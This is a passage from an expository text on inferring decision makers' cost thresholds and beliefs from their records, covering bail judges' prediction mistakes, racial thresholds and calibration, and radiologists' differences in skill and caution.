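Random slips have a limited effect on the inference. When the observer compares the doctor's rule with one wrong rule, only the cases on which the two differ matter, and her rule will match most of her decisions in those cases. If the rules differ on 1 case in 14,400 and she slips on a random 10% of all decisions, the observer needs about 68,000 decisions, instead of 43,000 without slips, to have a 95% probability that her rule matches more of them than the wrong rule does.

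Slips that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If the doctor departs from her own rule on more than half of the cases where it disagrees with a wrong rule, the wrong rule will fit better than hers, however long the record. When the two rules disagree on 1 case in 14,400, she need only depart from hers on slightly more than 1 in 28,800 of her patients, which could happen if she is a little more cautious with one rare kind of patient. When the classes are well separated and the rules disagree on 5% of cases, she would have to depart from hers on more than 2.5% of all patients. Whether the classes are well separated therefore affects how much the estimate can be trusted as well as how many decisions it takes.

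Robertson and colleagues, whose observer chooses which cases to show the expert, find that many imperfect experts can be represented as having uncertain preferences, as if $c$ varied from one decision to the next. They use this to handle random noise, disagreement between experts and systematic error. With this approach, the observer doesn't have to list the evidence that an expert might ignore. But the doctor who looks only at pain has a single $c$, which this approach would represent as sometimes below 0.2 and sometimes above 0.4. To infer her true $c$ from that spread, the observer would still need some idea of what caused it.

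### How wide to make the family

The doctor's preferences might also really vary from patient to patient. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), which compares doctors with a predictive model, allows the cost parameter to depend on the case, so a doctor may treat two patients with the same risk differently and be right by her own standards. For example, the size of a loan affects both the chance that the borrower defaults and how much a default would cost the lender. Doctors may likewise accept more false positives among patients in poor health, for whom a missed diagnosis would do more harm. The doctor who treats patients with only pain but not those with only an abnormal ECG may therefore be using all the evidence and consider a missed heart attack worse in the first group. If $c$ can vary freely with the evidence, this explanation fits any decisions,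 so the claim that she has a single $c$ is as much an assumption as the claim about what she ignores.

An observer who is unsure about the doctor's limitations can add more classes to the family. This makes it less likely that the true class is missing, but every added class is also another possible explanation of the record. For example, the observer could add a class that contains only the rule the doctor actually follows. That rule is the best in its class for every value of $c$, so the observer can no longer learn anything about $c$ from the record. This is the doctor who acts out of habit, whom an observer can't exclude from behaviour alone. MD-smoothness excludes her from the family whenever the true doctor has borderline patients, because the single rule matches the true doctor's rule perfectly at the true $c$ but stops matching it as soon as $c$ changes.

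The condition therefore partly serves the purpose that Armstrong and Mindermann give to normative assumptions. An observer can verify by calculation that a given family is smooth, but needs some other reason to leave the doctor of habit out of it, such as having asked the doctor how she decides or having seen her decisions change when the guidelines changed. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), a general framework for describing behaviour through its apparent goals and limitations, leaves open how far problems of this kind are identifiable. It describes the task ahead as balancing how complex a model of the decision maker is, how easily people can interpret it and whether data can determine it.

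## Bail judges with wrong beliefs or different aims

A family of rule classes lists the ways a decision maker might be imperfect, and the observer's conclusions depend on that list. An observer without a list can still learn something about $c$ by assuming only that the decision maker acts correctly on whatever they know. Under this assumption, a doctor may ignore half of a patient's file, as long as she makes the best use of the other half. But the observer then needs to know how often "yes" was correct, both among the cases where the decision maker said "yes" and among those where they said "no".

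### Bounds that need no rule class

Let $r_1$ be the share of the doctor's "yes" cases in which "yes" was correct, and $r_0$ the share of her "no" cases in which "yes" would have been correct. If she acts correctly on what she knows, then

$$r_0 \le c \le r_1.$$

If she changed every "yes" to "no", her expected loss would rise by $r_1 - c$ per case, as with a single patient whose risk is $r_1$. If $r_1$ were below $c$, the change would lower her loss, and she could have made it without any new evidence. So $r_1$ must be at least $c$. Changing every "no" to "yes" would raise her loss by $c - r_0$ per case, so $r_0$ must be at most $c$.

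Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call the general condition "no improving action switches". Someone who acts correctly on what they know can't gain by replacing every instance of one action with another. When the only actions are "yes" and "no", the condition reduces to the two inequalities above.

Without further assumptions, the observer can't narrow this range, because every $c$ between $r_0$ and $r_1$ fits the record. Suppose an assistant reads each file and tells the doctor only "yes" or "no", in exactly the pattern on record. A patient with a "yes" has a risk of $r_1$ and a patient with a "no" has a risk of $r_0$, so for any such $c$ the doctor does best to follow the assistant.

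For the doctor who treats exactly the patients with pain, the range is 0.083 to 0.35, the same as for an observer who knows that she looks only at pain. In the two squares, 65% of treated patients and 35% of untreated ones are having heart attacks, so $c$ lies between 0.35 and 0.65. That range includes 0.4 and 0.6, the two values that were possible when the observer had a list of classes.

The assumption is weak enough to allow some strange behaviour. Suppose a doctor in the first hospital treats only patients who have pain and a normal ECG, leaving even those with both signs untreated. The heart attack rate is 0.2 among the treated and 0.186 among the untreated, so the record is consistent with a $c$ between these numbers. These decisions would make sense for a doctor who can recognise pain with a normal ECG but can't tell the other patients apart.

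The assumption is very strong in another respect. If a doctor tosses a coin for every patient, $r_0$ and $r_1$ both equal the overall heart attack rate, which is 0.19 in that hospital. The observer would conclude that $c$ is exactly 0.19, because a doctor who knows nothing about her patients would treat some and not others only if she were indifferent. The range for $c$ generally widens as the decision maker knows more. With a perfect test, $r_0$ is 0 and $r_1$ is 1, so the observer again learns nothing about $c$.

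With more data, the observer can estimate the two ends of the range more precisely, but the range doesn't get narrower. With 1,000 treated patients and a rate of 0.35, the observer knows $r_1$ to within about 0.03 with 95% confidence.

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows the right answer, so the inequalities can be used to test the assumption itself. Suppose a subject has to say whether a crowded screen shows more red dots than blue, and the payoffs imply $c = 0.1$. A subject whose "no" answers are wrong 15% of the time fails the test, because even with poor eyesight they would do better by always saying "yes". *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) extends this approach to people who also choose how much evidence to gather. Outside the laboratory, records rarely include the right answer for every case.

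### A judge who knows more than the record

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) adapts these inequalities to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. These judges are asked to consider only the risk that a released defendant will fail to appear in court. If "yes" means detention, a false positive is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a false negative is releasing someone who doesn't appear. A judge who acts correctly then detains a defendant when the risk is at least $c$.

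The judge also has private information, because she sees the defendant and hears things in the courtroom that nobody records. An observer therefore could not find the switch from release to detention by computing $q(x)$ for each defendant. The inequalities still hold, whatever the judge knows.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have appeared. In Rambachan's main sample, judges released 72% of defendants, so the outcome is missing for the other 28%. The observer can compute $r_0$, the failure rate among released defendants, but not $r_1$, the failure rate among detained defendants had the judge released them. Without a limit on $r_1$, the observer learns only that $c$ is at least $r_0$, and could not show from any record that the judge had made a mistake.

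### How a judge can contradict herself

To make the judge's decisions testable, Rambachan divides the recorded characteristics into two kinds. Some may affect how bad the judge considers each error. For example, she may be more reluctant to detain young defendants. Others, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only how likely she thinks the defendant is to appear. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the second kind from the judge's objective.

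Among defendants who are alike in the first kind of characteristic, the judge then has a single $c$. The observer can divide these defendants into groups $g$ by the second kind, and the inequalities must hold in every group with the same $c$:

$$\max_g\, r_0(g) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min_g\, r_1(g).$$

Suppose Judge A releases some defendants with long records of missed court dates, and 35% of them fail to appear. She also detains some defendants with clean records, of whom at most 15% would have failed to appear. Releasing the first group was right only if her $c$ is at least 0.35, and detaining the second was right only if it is at most 0.15. No $c$ satisfies both conditions, so she made the wrong decision for at least one group.

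Rambachan calls this a misranking. What Judge A saw in the courtroom can't excuse it, because that information helped her choose whom to release in each group, so the rates already reflect it. Rambachan says that a judge makes *systematic prediction mistakes* if no $c$ and no private information could explain her decisions. He also proves the converse, that if there is no misranking, some $c$ and some private information would make all the judge's decisions correct.

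An observer who allows every recorded characteristic to affect the objective can't find a misranking, provided that the detained defendants in each group could be at least as risky as the released ones. Each group then has its own $c$, so the observer can't compare groups. Even with the exclusion restriction, the observer needs some limit on the missing outcomes. Without one, every detained defendant might have failed to appear if released, and the judge might have had perfectly accurate private information about them.

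### Other judges and the missing outcomes

New York assigns bail judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see comparable defendants. Rambachan uses the decisions of lenient judges to limit how risky a stricter judge's detained defendants could have been. Suppose Judge A and a more lenient Judge B both handle defendants with clean records, with these results:

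| Share of all defendants with clean records | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 20% | 2% |
| Released and failed to appear | 4% | 5% |
| Released and appeared | 76% | 93% |

If Judge B had released everyone, at most $5\% + 2\% = 7\%$ would have failed to appear, counting every detained defendant as a failure. The same limit applies to Judge A's defendants, because the assignment makes them comparable. The defendants she released account for 4 of the 7 percentage points, so those she detained account for at most 3. She detained 20% of her defendants, so at most $3/20 = 15\%$ of those detained would have failed to appear.

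In general, write $D$ for the share of a group that a judge detains and $F$ for the share that she releases and that then fails to appear. The bound for Judge A is

$$r_1^A \le \frac{D_B + F_B - F_A}{D_A}.$$

The bound requires only that the two judges see comparable defendants. Judge B needn't be a good judge, the two may have different aims and different private information, and Judge B may detain some people whom Judge A would release. The bound is tight when Judge B detains hardly anyone. With a less lenient Judge B, it may exceed 100%, which makes it uninformative.

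### Twenty-five judges in New York

Rambachan's data cover all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. About 758,000 cases required a decision about release. About 569,000 of these, heard by 265 judges, remain after further restrictions. He tests the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 and together heard 243,118.

Even this many cases are too few to compare defendants who match on every recorded characteristic. Reducing each characteristic to yes or no would still produce 134,062 groups, with about four cases each. Rambachan instead trains a model to predict failures to appear from the decisions of other judges, and sorts the defendants into ten equal bands of predicted risk. He then checks whether the defendants a judge released from the riskier half failed to appear more often than those she detained from the safer half could have if released.

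Grouping defendants in this way doesn't create false misrankings. If a single $c$ satisfies the inequalities in every small group, it also satisfies them when the observer merges groups, because merging only averages the rates. An inaccurate model would make real misrankings harder to find by mixing risky and safe defendants in the same band.

Rambachan repeats the test with different assumptions about what may affect the judge's objective. In the table, age means whether the defendant is over 25.

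| What may affect $c$ | Judges who fail at the 5% level | Judges who still fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The correction is needed because one judge in 20 could fail a test at the 5% level by chance. With it, Rambachan can be 95% confident that every failure in a given row is genuine. His estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the smallest figure, 5 of 25. The published version, Rambachan (2024), also gives at least 20%, for mistakes about "misconduct risk". The 20% figure describes the busiest judges, who may not be typical of all 265.

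More judges fail in the last row than in the first, which is odd. If one $c$ for everybody can explain a judge's decisions, so can a separate $c$ for each combination of race and charge, so allowing for more characteristics should not make more judges fail. The increase must therefore come from how the test groups the cases and how well it detects misrankings, not from the judges. This suggests that the exact number of failures depends on such details, although some judges fail in every row.

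The result also holds under several changes to the method. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider judges who care about re-arrest as well as failure to appear. When either event counts as misconduct, at least 64% of the 25 judges make decisions that no $c$ can explain. When judges may weigh failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the share is at least 20%. Separate weights give a judge more ways to justify a decision, so 20% is the more cautious figure.

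### Beliefs that vary too little

A misranking shows that something is wrong with a judge's decisions, but Rambachan also wants to identify the problem. He considers a judge who has a single $c$ and whose beliefs about risk may be wrong. She detains a defendant when the risk she perceives is at least $c$, but the true risk at which she detains can differ between groups.

In the invented example, Judge A behaves as if her threshold in true risk were at most 0.15 for clean records and at least 0.35 for long ones. Rambachan compares the two thresholds using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 0.176 at a true risk of 0.15 and 0.538 at 0.35, about three times as high. Since Judge A perceives the same risk at both thresholds, she underestimates the ratio between the two groups' odds by a factor of at least three. If the true odds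 of failure were 12 times as high for defendants with long records as for those with clean ones, she would be acting as if they were at most four times as high.

Rambachan computes this ratio for each judge who failed the test, comparing defendants in the highest and lowest bands of predicted risk. Whenever the data were informative, the judges' implied beliefs varied less than the true risks. He suggests that judges may be inattentive, assuming a defendant is roughly average instead of looking closely at the record, but he doesn't test that explanation.

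The largest misranking for each of these judges involved defendants in the two highest or the two lowest bands. In the six middle bands, all the judges' decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs. But the predicted risks in those bands are close together, which makes the test less likely to detect a misranking, so the judges' beliefs may still have been inaccurate there.

The mistakes affected many cases. Rambachan and Ludwig calculate the share of cases that would have to be excluded for a single $c$ for each combination of race and age to explain the rest. For the median judge among the 12 who failed, that share was about 31%. By that judge's own standards, the mistakes were as bad as a rise of 9.9 percentage points in the share of released defendants who failed to appear.

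Rambachan also simulates replacing these judges with an algorithm that uses only the recorded characteristics. An algorithm that decides only the cases in the highest and lowest bands never does worse than the judges, and it can improve the worst-case estimate of social welfare by up to 20%. An algorithm that decides every case does no better than the judges, or does worse, when society's $c$ is between about 0.23 and 0.44. Rambachan thinks the judges' aims may be close to society's in that range and that they may have useful private information about the remaining defendants. If so, an observer who treated every departure from the algorithm as a mistake would be wrong about many of them.

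### Mistakes the test misses and aims it mistakes for errors

The test detects a wrong belief only if the error affects some groups more than others. Suppose a judge believes that every defendant's odds of failing to appear are twice their true value. With $c = 0.4$, she detains defendants whose true risk is at least 0.25, whatever their record. Her decisions contain no misranking, so the observer concludes that her beliefs are correct and her $c$ is 0.25. The same problem arose with the doctor who underestimated every patient's risk by a factor of three. A judge who passes the test may therefore still have badly wrong beliefs, which makes 20% a lower bound for this reason as well as for statistical ones.

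A judge with accurate beliefs may still fail the test if her objective depends on something the observer excluded. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which are not in the data. Suppose a judge is reluctant to detain defendants who care for small children alone, and these defendants miss court more often because they can't find childcare. She would knowingly release some high-risk defendants, and the observer would see a misranking. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that they are testing two claims together, that the judge's beliefs are accurate and that the exclusion restriction is correct, so a failure shows only that at least one of them is false.

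Rambachan offers three defences of an exclusion restriction: other researchers commonly make the same assumption, the law may forbid judges to consider a characteristic, or the conclusion may stay the same when the observer tries several restrictions. The legal defence supports a different conclusion from the one he wants, because a judge who weighs family circumstances when the law forbids it has broken a rule but hasn't mispredicted anything. Trying several restrictions is more convincing. It shows that standards that vary with race, age and charge can't explain the failures, but none of the alternatives he reports lets standards vary with a defendant's criminal record.

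The assignment of judges is a smaller concern. Rambachan checks whether lenient and strict judges see similar defendants and finds only small differences. In a joint test, the imbalance is not significant in the whole sample or in any subgroup except young Black defendants. That exception matters because for 9 of the 12 judges who failed when $c$ could depend on race and age, the largest misranking involved Black defendants. Still, the differences are probably too small to explain the result.

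The decisions also predate New York's 2019 change to its rules for setting bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the findings apply to judges working under the new rules.

### One threshold or two

The table of failures shows that letting judges have a different $c$ for each race doesn't reduce the number who fail, but it doesn't show whether judges do have different thresholds. A gap in detention rates wouldn't show this either, because the groups may differ in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, use the assignment of judges in New York to estimate the average risk of each group. They attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, so differences in risk don't account for that part. With a more detailed model, they find evidence of both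 racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

If the Black defendants a judge detains have a lower average risk of failing to appear than the white defendants the judge detains, the judge may still have used the same threshold for both groups. The average depends on how far the detained defendants are above the threshold as well as on where the threshold is. Suppose a judge uses a threshold of 0.3 for everyone. If one group's detained defendants all have a risk of 0.35 and the other's all have a risk of 0.8, comparing the averages will make the judge seem far harsher towards the first group.

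Researchers call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, because the average includes people who are far from the margin between the two decisions. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) discusses earlier attempts to avoid this problem in tests for bias in police searches. Critics objected that those tests relied on restrictive assumptions about unobserved differences between Black and white motorists.

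Laidlaw and Russell estimate $c$ separately for each group and connect the comparison of thresholds to a fairness standard called *group calibration*. A decision rule meets this standard if, for some score $r(x)$ and cutoff $t$, the decision is "yes" exactly when $r(x) \ge t$ and, among cases with the same score, "yes" is correct equally often in every group.

Their Lemma 5.2 states that a decision maker who uses all the evidence correctly and has the same $c$ for every group satisfies group calibration. This follows from taking the posterior probability $q(x)$ as the score and $c$ as the cutoff, because two defendants with the same $q$ are equally likely to fail to appear, whatever their group.

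The lemma also states a converse, that a rule does not satisfy group calibration if two groups have different thresholds and some cases have posterior probabilities between those thresholds. The converse is false as stated. Suppose the judge uses a threshold of 0.3 for group one and 0.5 for group two. In group one, half of the detained defendants have a risk of 0.4 and half have a risk of 0.8. In group two, every detained defendant has a risk of 0.6. Every released defendant in either group has a risk of 0.1.

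The rule satisfies group calibration if the score is the decision itself, with 1 for detention and 0 for release. Among defendants with a score of 1, the failure rate is 0.6 in both groups, and among those with a score of 0, it is 0.1 in both. This contradicts the converse, which implies that the rule can't satisfy group calibration because the thresholds differ and the defendants at 0.4 lie between them.

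The judge in this example never treats two defendants with the same risk differently, so a single threshold of 0.3 would explain all her decisions. That changes if a quarter of the released defendants in group two have a risk of 0.4 and the rest have a risk of zero, which keeps their average at 0.1. The judge then detains defendants with a risk of 0.4 in group one but releases defendants with the same risk in group two. The failure rates still match, so the rule still satisfies group calibration.

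The converse fails because the definition accepts any score, even one that ignores most of the evidence. An observer who wants to know whether the thresholds differ should therefore estimate them and not rely on group calibration. If the judge uses all the evidence and the observer knows every $q(x)$, the observer can tell from the defendants at 0.4 whether the thresholds differ. If the observer doesn't know what evidence the judge uses, the inequalities at the start of this section put $c$ between 0.1 and 0.6 for both groups, so the judge may have one threshold or two.

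Even clear evidence of different treatment at the same risk wouldn't show that the judge cares less about needlessly detaining people in group one. She may have a $c$ of 0.5 for everyone but overestimate the odds of failure in group one by a factor of 7/3. She then judges a true risk of 0.3 in that group to be 0.5, so she detains from a true risk of 0.3 upwards, as if she had a lower threshold for the group. Comparing defendants with different records doesn't help, because the error is the same for everyone in the group. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer would need other evidence of what the judge believes, such as her estimates of how likely each defendant is to appear.

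## Radiologists who differ in skill and in caution

Suppose two radiologists read chest X-rays from similar patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 7% of them and the other in 10%. The second may consider a missed pneumonia worse than the first does, and so diagnose more of the doubtful cases, or may be less skilled at reading the images. Earlier studies often ruled out one explanation by assumption. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, assumed that all doctors rank patients equally well and differ only in their thresholds. Currie and MacLeod (2017) assumed that doctors have the same preferences and differ in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allow radiologists to differ in both.

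### If everyone ranked patients alike

Suppose first that all radiologists rank patients by risk in the same order, and that each diagnoses everyone above their own cutoff. Of any two radiologists, the one who diagnoses more patients would then diagnose everyone the other would. Economists call this *monotonicity*. A monotone rule class has the same property, except that here the rules belong to different people.

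With monotonicity, an observer can learn about $c$ without knowing which of the diagnosed patients were ill. Suppose that out of 1,000 similar patients, A diagnoses 70 and misses 20 who have pneumonia, while B diagnoses 100 and misses 17. The 30 additional patients B diagnoses must include exactly 3 with pneumonia, or 10%. B chose to diagnose these 30 and A chose not to, so if both judge risks correctly, $c$ is at most 0.1 for B and at least 0.1 for A, which makes B the more cautious of the two.

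Now suppose that A diagnoses 70 patients and misses 10, while B diagnoses 100 and misses 20. Since A misses only 10, A must diagnose at least 10 of the 20 patients B misses. So B does not diagnose everyone A does. The two agree on at most 60 diagnoses, and B diagnoses at least 40 patients whom A does not.

Caution alone can't explain B's record. B diagnoses 30 more patients than A but finds 10 fewer of the sick ones, so B makes 40 more false positives. If B read the images as well as A, B would have made fewer errors of both kinds by using A's cutoff, whatever B's $c$.

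In general, write $P$ for the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses and $M$ for the share who have pneumonia and go undiagnosed. If two radiologists are equally skilled and see the same mix of patients, then

$$-1 \;\le\; \frac{M_B - M_A}{P_B - P_A} \;\le\; 0.$$

If two radiologists are equally skilled, the ratio can't be positive, because lowering the cutoff never adds misses. It also can't be below −1, because each additional diagnosis finds at most one sick patient. So if radiologists can be ranked by skill, a positive ratio, such as the 1/3 in the second example, means that the one who diagnoses more is less skilled, and a ratio below −1 means that the same radiologist is more skilled. A ratio from −1 to 0 doesn't show whether either is more skilled.

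Equally skilled radiologists can still violate monotonicity. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about individual patients even though their overall rates satisfy the inequality. A ratio outside the range therefore rules out both equal skill and monotonicity, but radiologists whose ratio falls inside it may still differ in skill or violate monotonicity.

### More diagnoses and more misses

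Chan and colleagues analysed 4.66 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. They count a patient as diagnosed if the records show pneumonia within a 24-hour window around the X-ray order. They count a patient as missed if there was no diagnosis at first but the records show pneumonia between 12 hours and ten days later. Usually nobody can tell whether a patient who took antibiotics really had pneumonia, so the true outcome is unknown for the diagnosed patients.

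X-rays typically go to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment should be close to random among patients who come to the same hospital at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, but they hardly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed often. The remaining imbalance was small across all 104 hospital groups, and negligible in 44 groups where patients' ages were balanced between radiologists.

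Radiologists' diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile to 12.3% at the 90th, and their miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude X-rays ordered for unrelated reasons, such as a broken rib, and adjust for infections that developed after the first visit. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, since half of the radiologists read about 500 X-rays or fewer and misses are rare.

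Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. Each additional percentage point of diagnoses was associated with 0.29 additional points of misses (standard error 0.03). If the radiologists were equally skilled, this slope would be between −1 and 0. In the 44 balanced groups, the slope was 0.34. Chan and colleagues also tried 1,024 combinations of controls for patient characteristics, and none brought the slope close to zero.

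The size of the slope is less certain than its sign. The estimate of 0.29 comes from measuring how often a patient's radiologist diagnoses *other* patients. When Chan and colleagues used each radiologist's rate over all patients instead, the slope was only 0.08. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains why estimates that use all patients are biased when there are many decision makers. The measured rate includes the decision about the patient, so the estimate partly reflects the relation between decision and outcome within individual cases. That relation is negative in this study because a diagnosed patient can't count as missed, and it pulls the slope down.

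Misses are also hard to measure, because a miss is counted only if the patient returns to a veterans' facility and a doctor there recognises the pneumonia. But the results were similar for patients who mainly used these facilities, and when only patients likely to be admitted to hospital could count as missed.

### A noisy image and a cutoff

To estimate what the radiologists were trying to achieve, Chan and colleagues add a model of how they decide. Each patient has a hidden severity $\nu$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and has pneumonia if $\nu$ exceeds $\bar\nu$. The radiologist sees only a signal $w$, also standard normal, whose correlation with $\nu$, written $\alpha$, represents the radiologist's skill. A radiologist with $\alpha = 1$ could diagnose every case correctly from the image, while one with $\alpha$ close to 0 would learn almost nothing from it.

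A false positive costs the radiologist 1 and a miss costs $\beta$, so $c = 1/(1+\beta)$. Given the signal, the patient's severity is $\alpha w$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. The risk of pneumonia is therefore

$$q(w) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\nu - \alpha w}{\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The radiologist diagnoses when this risk is at least $c$. Setting $q(w) = c$ and solving for the signal gives the cutoff

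$$\tau = \frac{\bar\nu - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-c)}{\alpha}.$$

The cutoff depends on skill as well as on costs. The study estimates that $\bar\nu = 1.635$, which means that 5.1% of the patients have pneumonia. It also estimates that the average $\beta$ is 6.71, which makes $c$ about 0.13. The table applies the formula to two radiologists with this $c$, one at the 10th percentile of skill and the other at the 90th.

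| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation $\alpha$ | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Patients diagnosed | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Patients missed | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| True $\beta$ | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| $\beta$ inferred if $\alpha$ were 0.85 for both | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients because a less informative image leaves more of them with a risk above 13%. This radiologist also misses more cases, which is the pattern in the data. An observer who assumed both had the average skill of 0.85 and inferred $\beta$ from how often they diagnose would conclude that the less skilled one was considerably more cautious.

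A radiologist who learned nothing from the images would put every patient's risk at 5.1%, which is below 13%, and so would diagnose no one. With these costs, more skill means more diagnoses up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.72 and fewer beyond it. Most of the radiologists in the study were beyond that point.

### Estimated costs and the effect of guidelines

According to the estimates, radiologists differ moderately in how they weigh the two errors. The cost ratio $\beta$ is 5.60 at the 10th percentile and 7.91 at the 90th, so $c$ falls from about 0.15 to 0.11. The estimated average $\beta$ is 6.71, with a standard error of 1.69, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.4 to 10.

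Chan and colleagues then simulate radiologists who differ in only one respect. Giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same $\beta$ would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. So skill explains most of the differences in patient outcomes, but both skill and preferences affect diagnosis rates.

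If radiologists differed only in caution, a hospital could reduce the harm from errors by requiring everyone to use the same cutoff. In the simulations, where they also differed in skill, the best such cutoff slightly increased the total harm, because it reduced false positives but led to more misses, which are more harmful. Letting the cutoff vary with skill helped only a little. Raising the skill of the weakest radiologists helped much more. Having two radiologists read each image reduced the total harm by 35%, though this assumes that their mistakes are independent.

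These comparisons count a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false positive, which is the average of the radiologists' ratios. Society may weigh the errors differently, but training still does better than a common cutoff if society's ratio is between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the radiologists' ratios. Far outside that range, a common cutoff does better because most radiologists would be weighing the two errors wrongly.

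The study's notion of skill also covers more than eyesight or talent. More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays, and they spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones. The doctor who orders the X-ray also takes part in the diagnosis, so a radiologist who explains findings badly may appear less skilled.

### Which results depend on the normal distribution

The finding that radiologists differ in skill requires only near-random assignment and a reasonable measure of misses, but the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ require an assumption about how signals are distributed.

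We can see why by plotting the share of sick patients a radiologist diagnoses against the share of healthy patients they diagnose. As the cutoff falls, both shares rise and trace out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve. The slope at the chosen point shows how many more sick patients the radiologist would find by accepting a few more false positives. A radiologist who has chosen the best point must consider that exchange just worthwhile, so the slope reveals $\beta$.

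But one radiologist's record gives only one point, and many curves with different slopes pass through it. Assuming that signals are normal leaves just one curve. Without that assumption, an observer can still use the bounds from the section on bail judges, which require only that a radiologist acts correctly on what they know. For the less skilled radiologist in the table, about 1.7% of the undiagnosed patients and 30% of the diagnosed ones have pneumonia, so $c$ lies between 0.017 and 0.30. A miss could therefore be from 2.3 to 56 times as bad as a false positive.

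Even these bounds use a pneumonia prevalence of 5.1%, which also comes from the model. Without assuming that signals are normally distributed, Chan and colleagues can say only that prevalence is between 1.5% and 7.3%. The policy comparisons and the shares of variation due to skill depend on the same assumption. They remain similar under several other changes to the model, such as letting skill and $\beta$ be correlated, but those versions still assume normal signals.

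The fit isn't perfect either. For 597 of the 3,199 radiologists, the adjusted rates implied that they had found more than 100% of the patients with pneumonia, mostly because they missed fewer patients than the number expected to fall ill after the first visit. Chan and colleagues plotted their shares as 100%. Such results can arise by chance when misses are rare, or from a wrong adjustment.

The model also assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. If they don't, the observer can't separate a radiologist's preferences from their beliefs about their skill, because both affect only the cutoff. Chan and colleagues show that most of the cutoffs could also come from radiologists who all had a $\beta$ of 6.71 but were sometimes wrong about their skill. In that case, the less skilled ones would tend to overestimate their skill. Some of the apparent difference in caution between the 10th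 and 90th percentiles may therefore come from radiologists misjudging their skill.

### Testing monotonicity among judges and examiners

Many researchers who aren't trying to infer anyone's objective also rely on monotonicity. To estimate what detention does to defendants, for example, they compare people who happened to get strict judges with those who got lenient ones. The comparison has a clear meaning if monotonicity holds, so that strict judges detain everyone the lenient ones would. Applying the same method to the radiologists would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing patients, and so giving them antibiotics, makes them more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

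Researchers commonly check monotonicity by dividing cases into groups, such as older and younger patients, and testing whether decision makers who say "yes" more often overall also do so in each group. The radiologists passed all 16 versions of this check that Chan and colleagues tried. The check missed the violation of monotonicity because the radiologists differed in how well they recognised pneumonia, which is not among the recorded characteristics used to form the groups.

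Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, derive a test that uses all the relevant information in the decisions and outcomes. For any range of outcomes, such as being arrested again within a year, the share of all defendants who are released and have an outcome in that range must not rise as judges become stricter, and the share who are detained and have an outcome in that range must not fall. Comparing radiologists' miss rates is one instance of this test, with "undiagnosed and returned with pneumonia" as the outcome. Coulibaly and colleagues also prove that if all these conditions hold, some set of judges who satisfy the assumptions could have produced the data, so without further assumptions or data, no other test can detect a violation that this one misses.

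In existing data on judges, the test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. The judges may have ranked defendants differently, but the test also assumes that judges affect the outcome only through the decision under study. A judge who detains more people may also impose different fines or sentences. The study of radiologists avoids this ambiguity because a miss depends only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient has pneumonia.

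Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie proposed *average monotonicity*, an assumption weaker than strict monotonicity. It requires that, for each case, the people who would say "yes" have an average "yes" rate at least as high as the whole group's. Suppose three radiologists with equal caseloads diagnose 7%, 10% and 14% of patients. Strict monotonicity rules out any patient whom the first and third would diagnose but the second would not. Average monotonicity allows such a patient, since the first and third average 10.5% and all three average 10.3%. In a guide revised in June 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test this condition with an estimator that avoids the bias from counting a case's own decision.

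The slope of 0.29 rules out average monotonicity for the radiologists too. But even where average monotonicity holds, it isn't enough to infer objectives from. Chan and colleagues prove that it can hold in a large group whose members differ in skill, as long as skill is unrelated to how often they say "yes". Two radiologists in such a group might both diagnose 11% of their patients, one with an $\alpha$ of 0.76 and the other with 0.93. The formula for the cutoff implies that the first would consider a miss 6.2 times as bad as a false positive, and the second 10.2 times.

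## People who choose with random error

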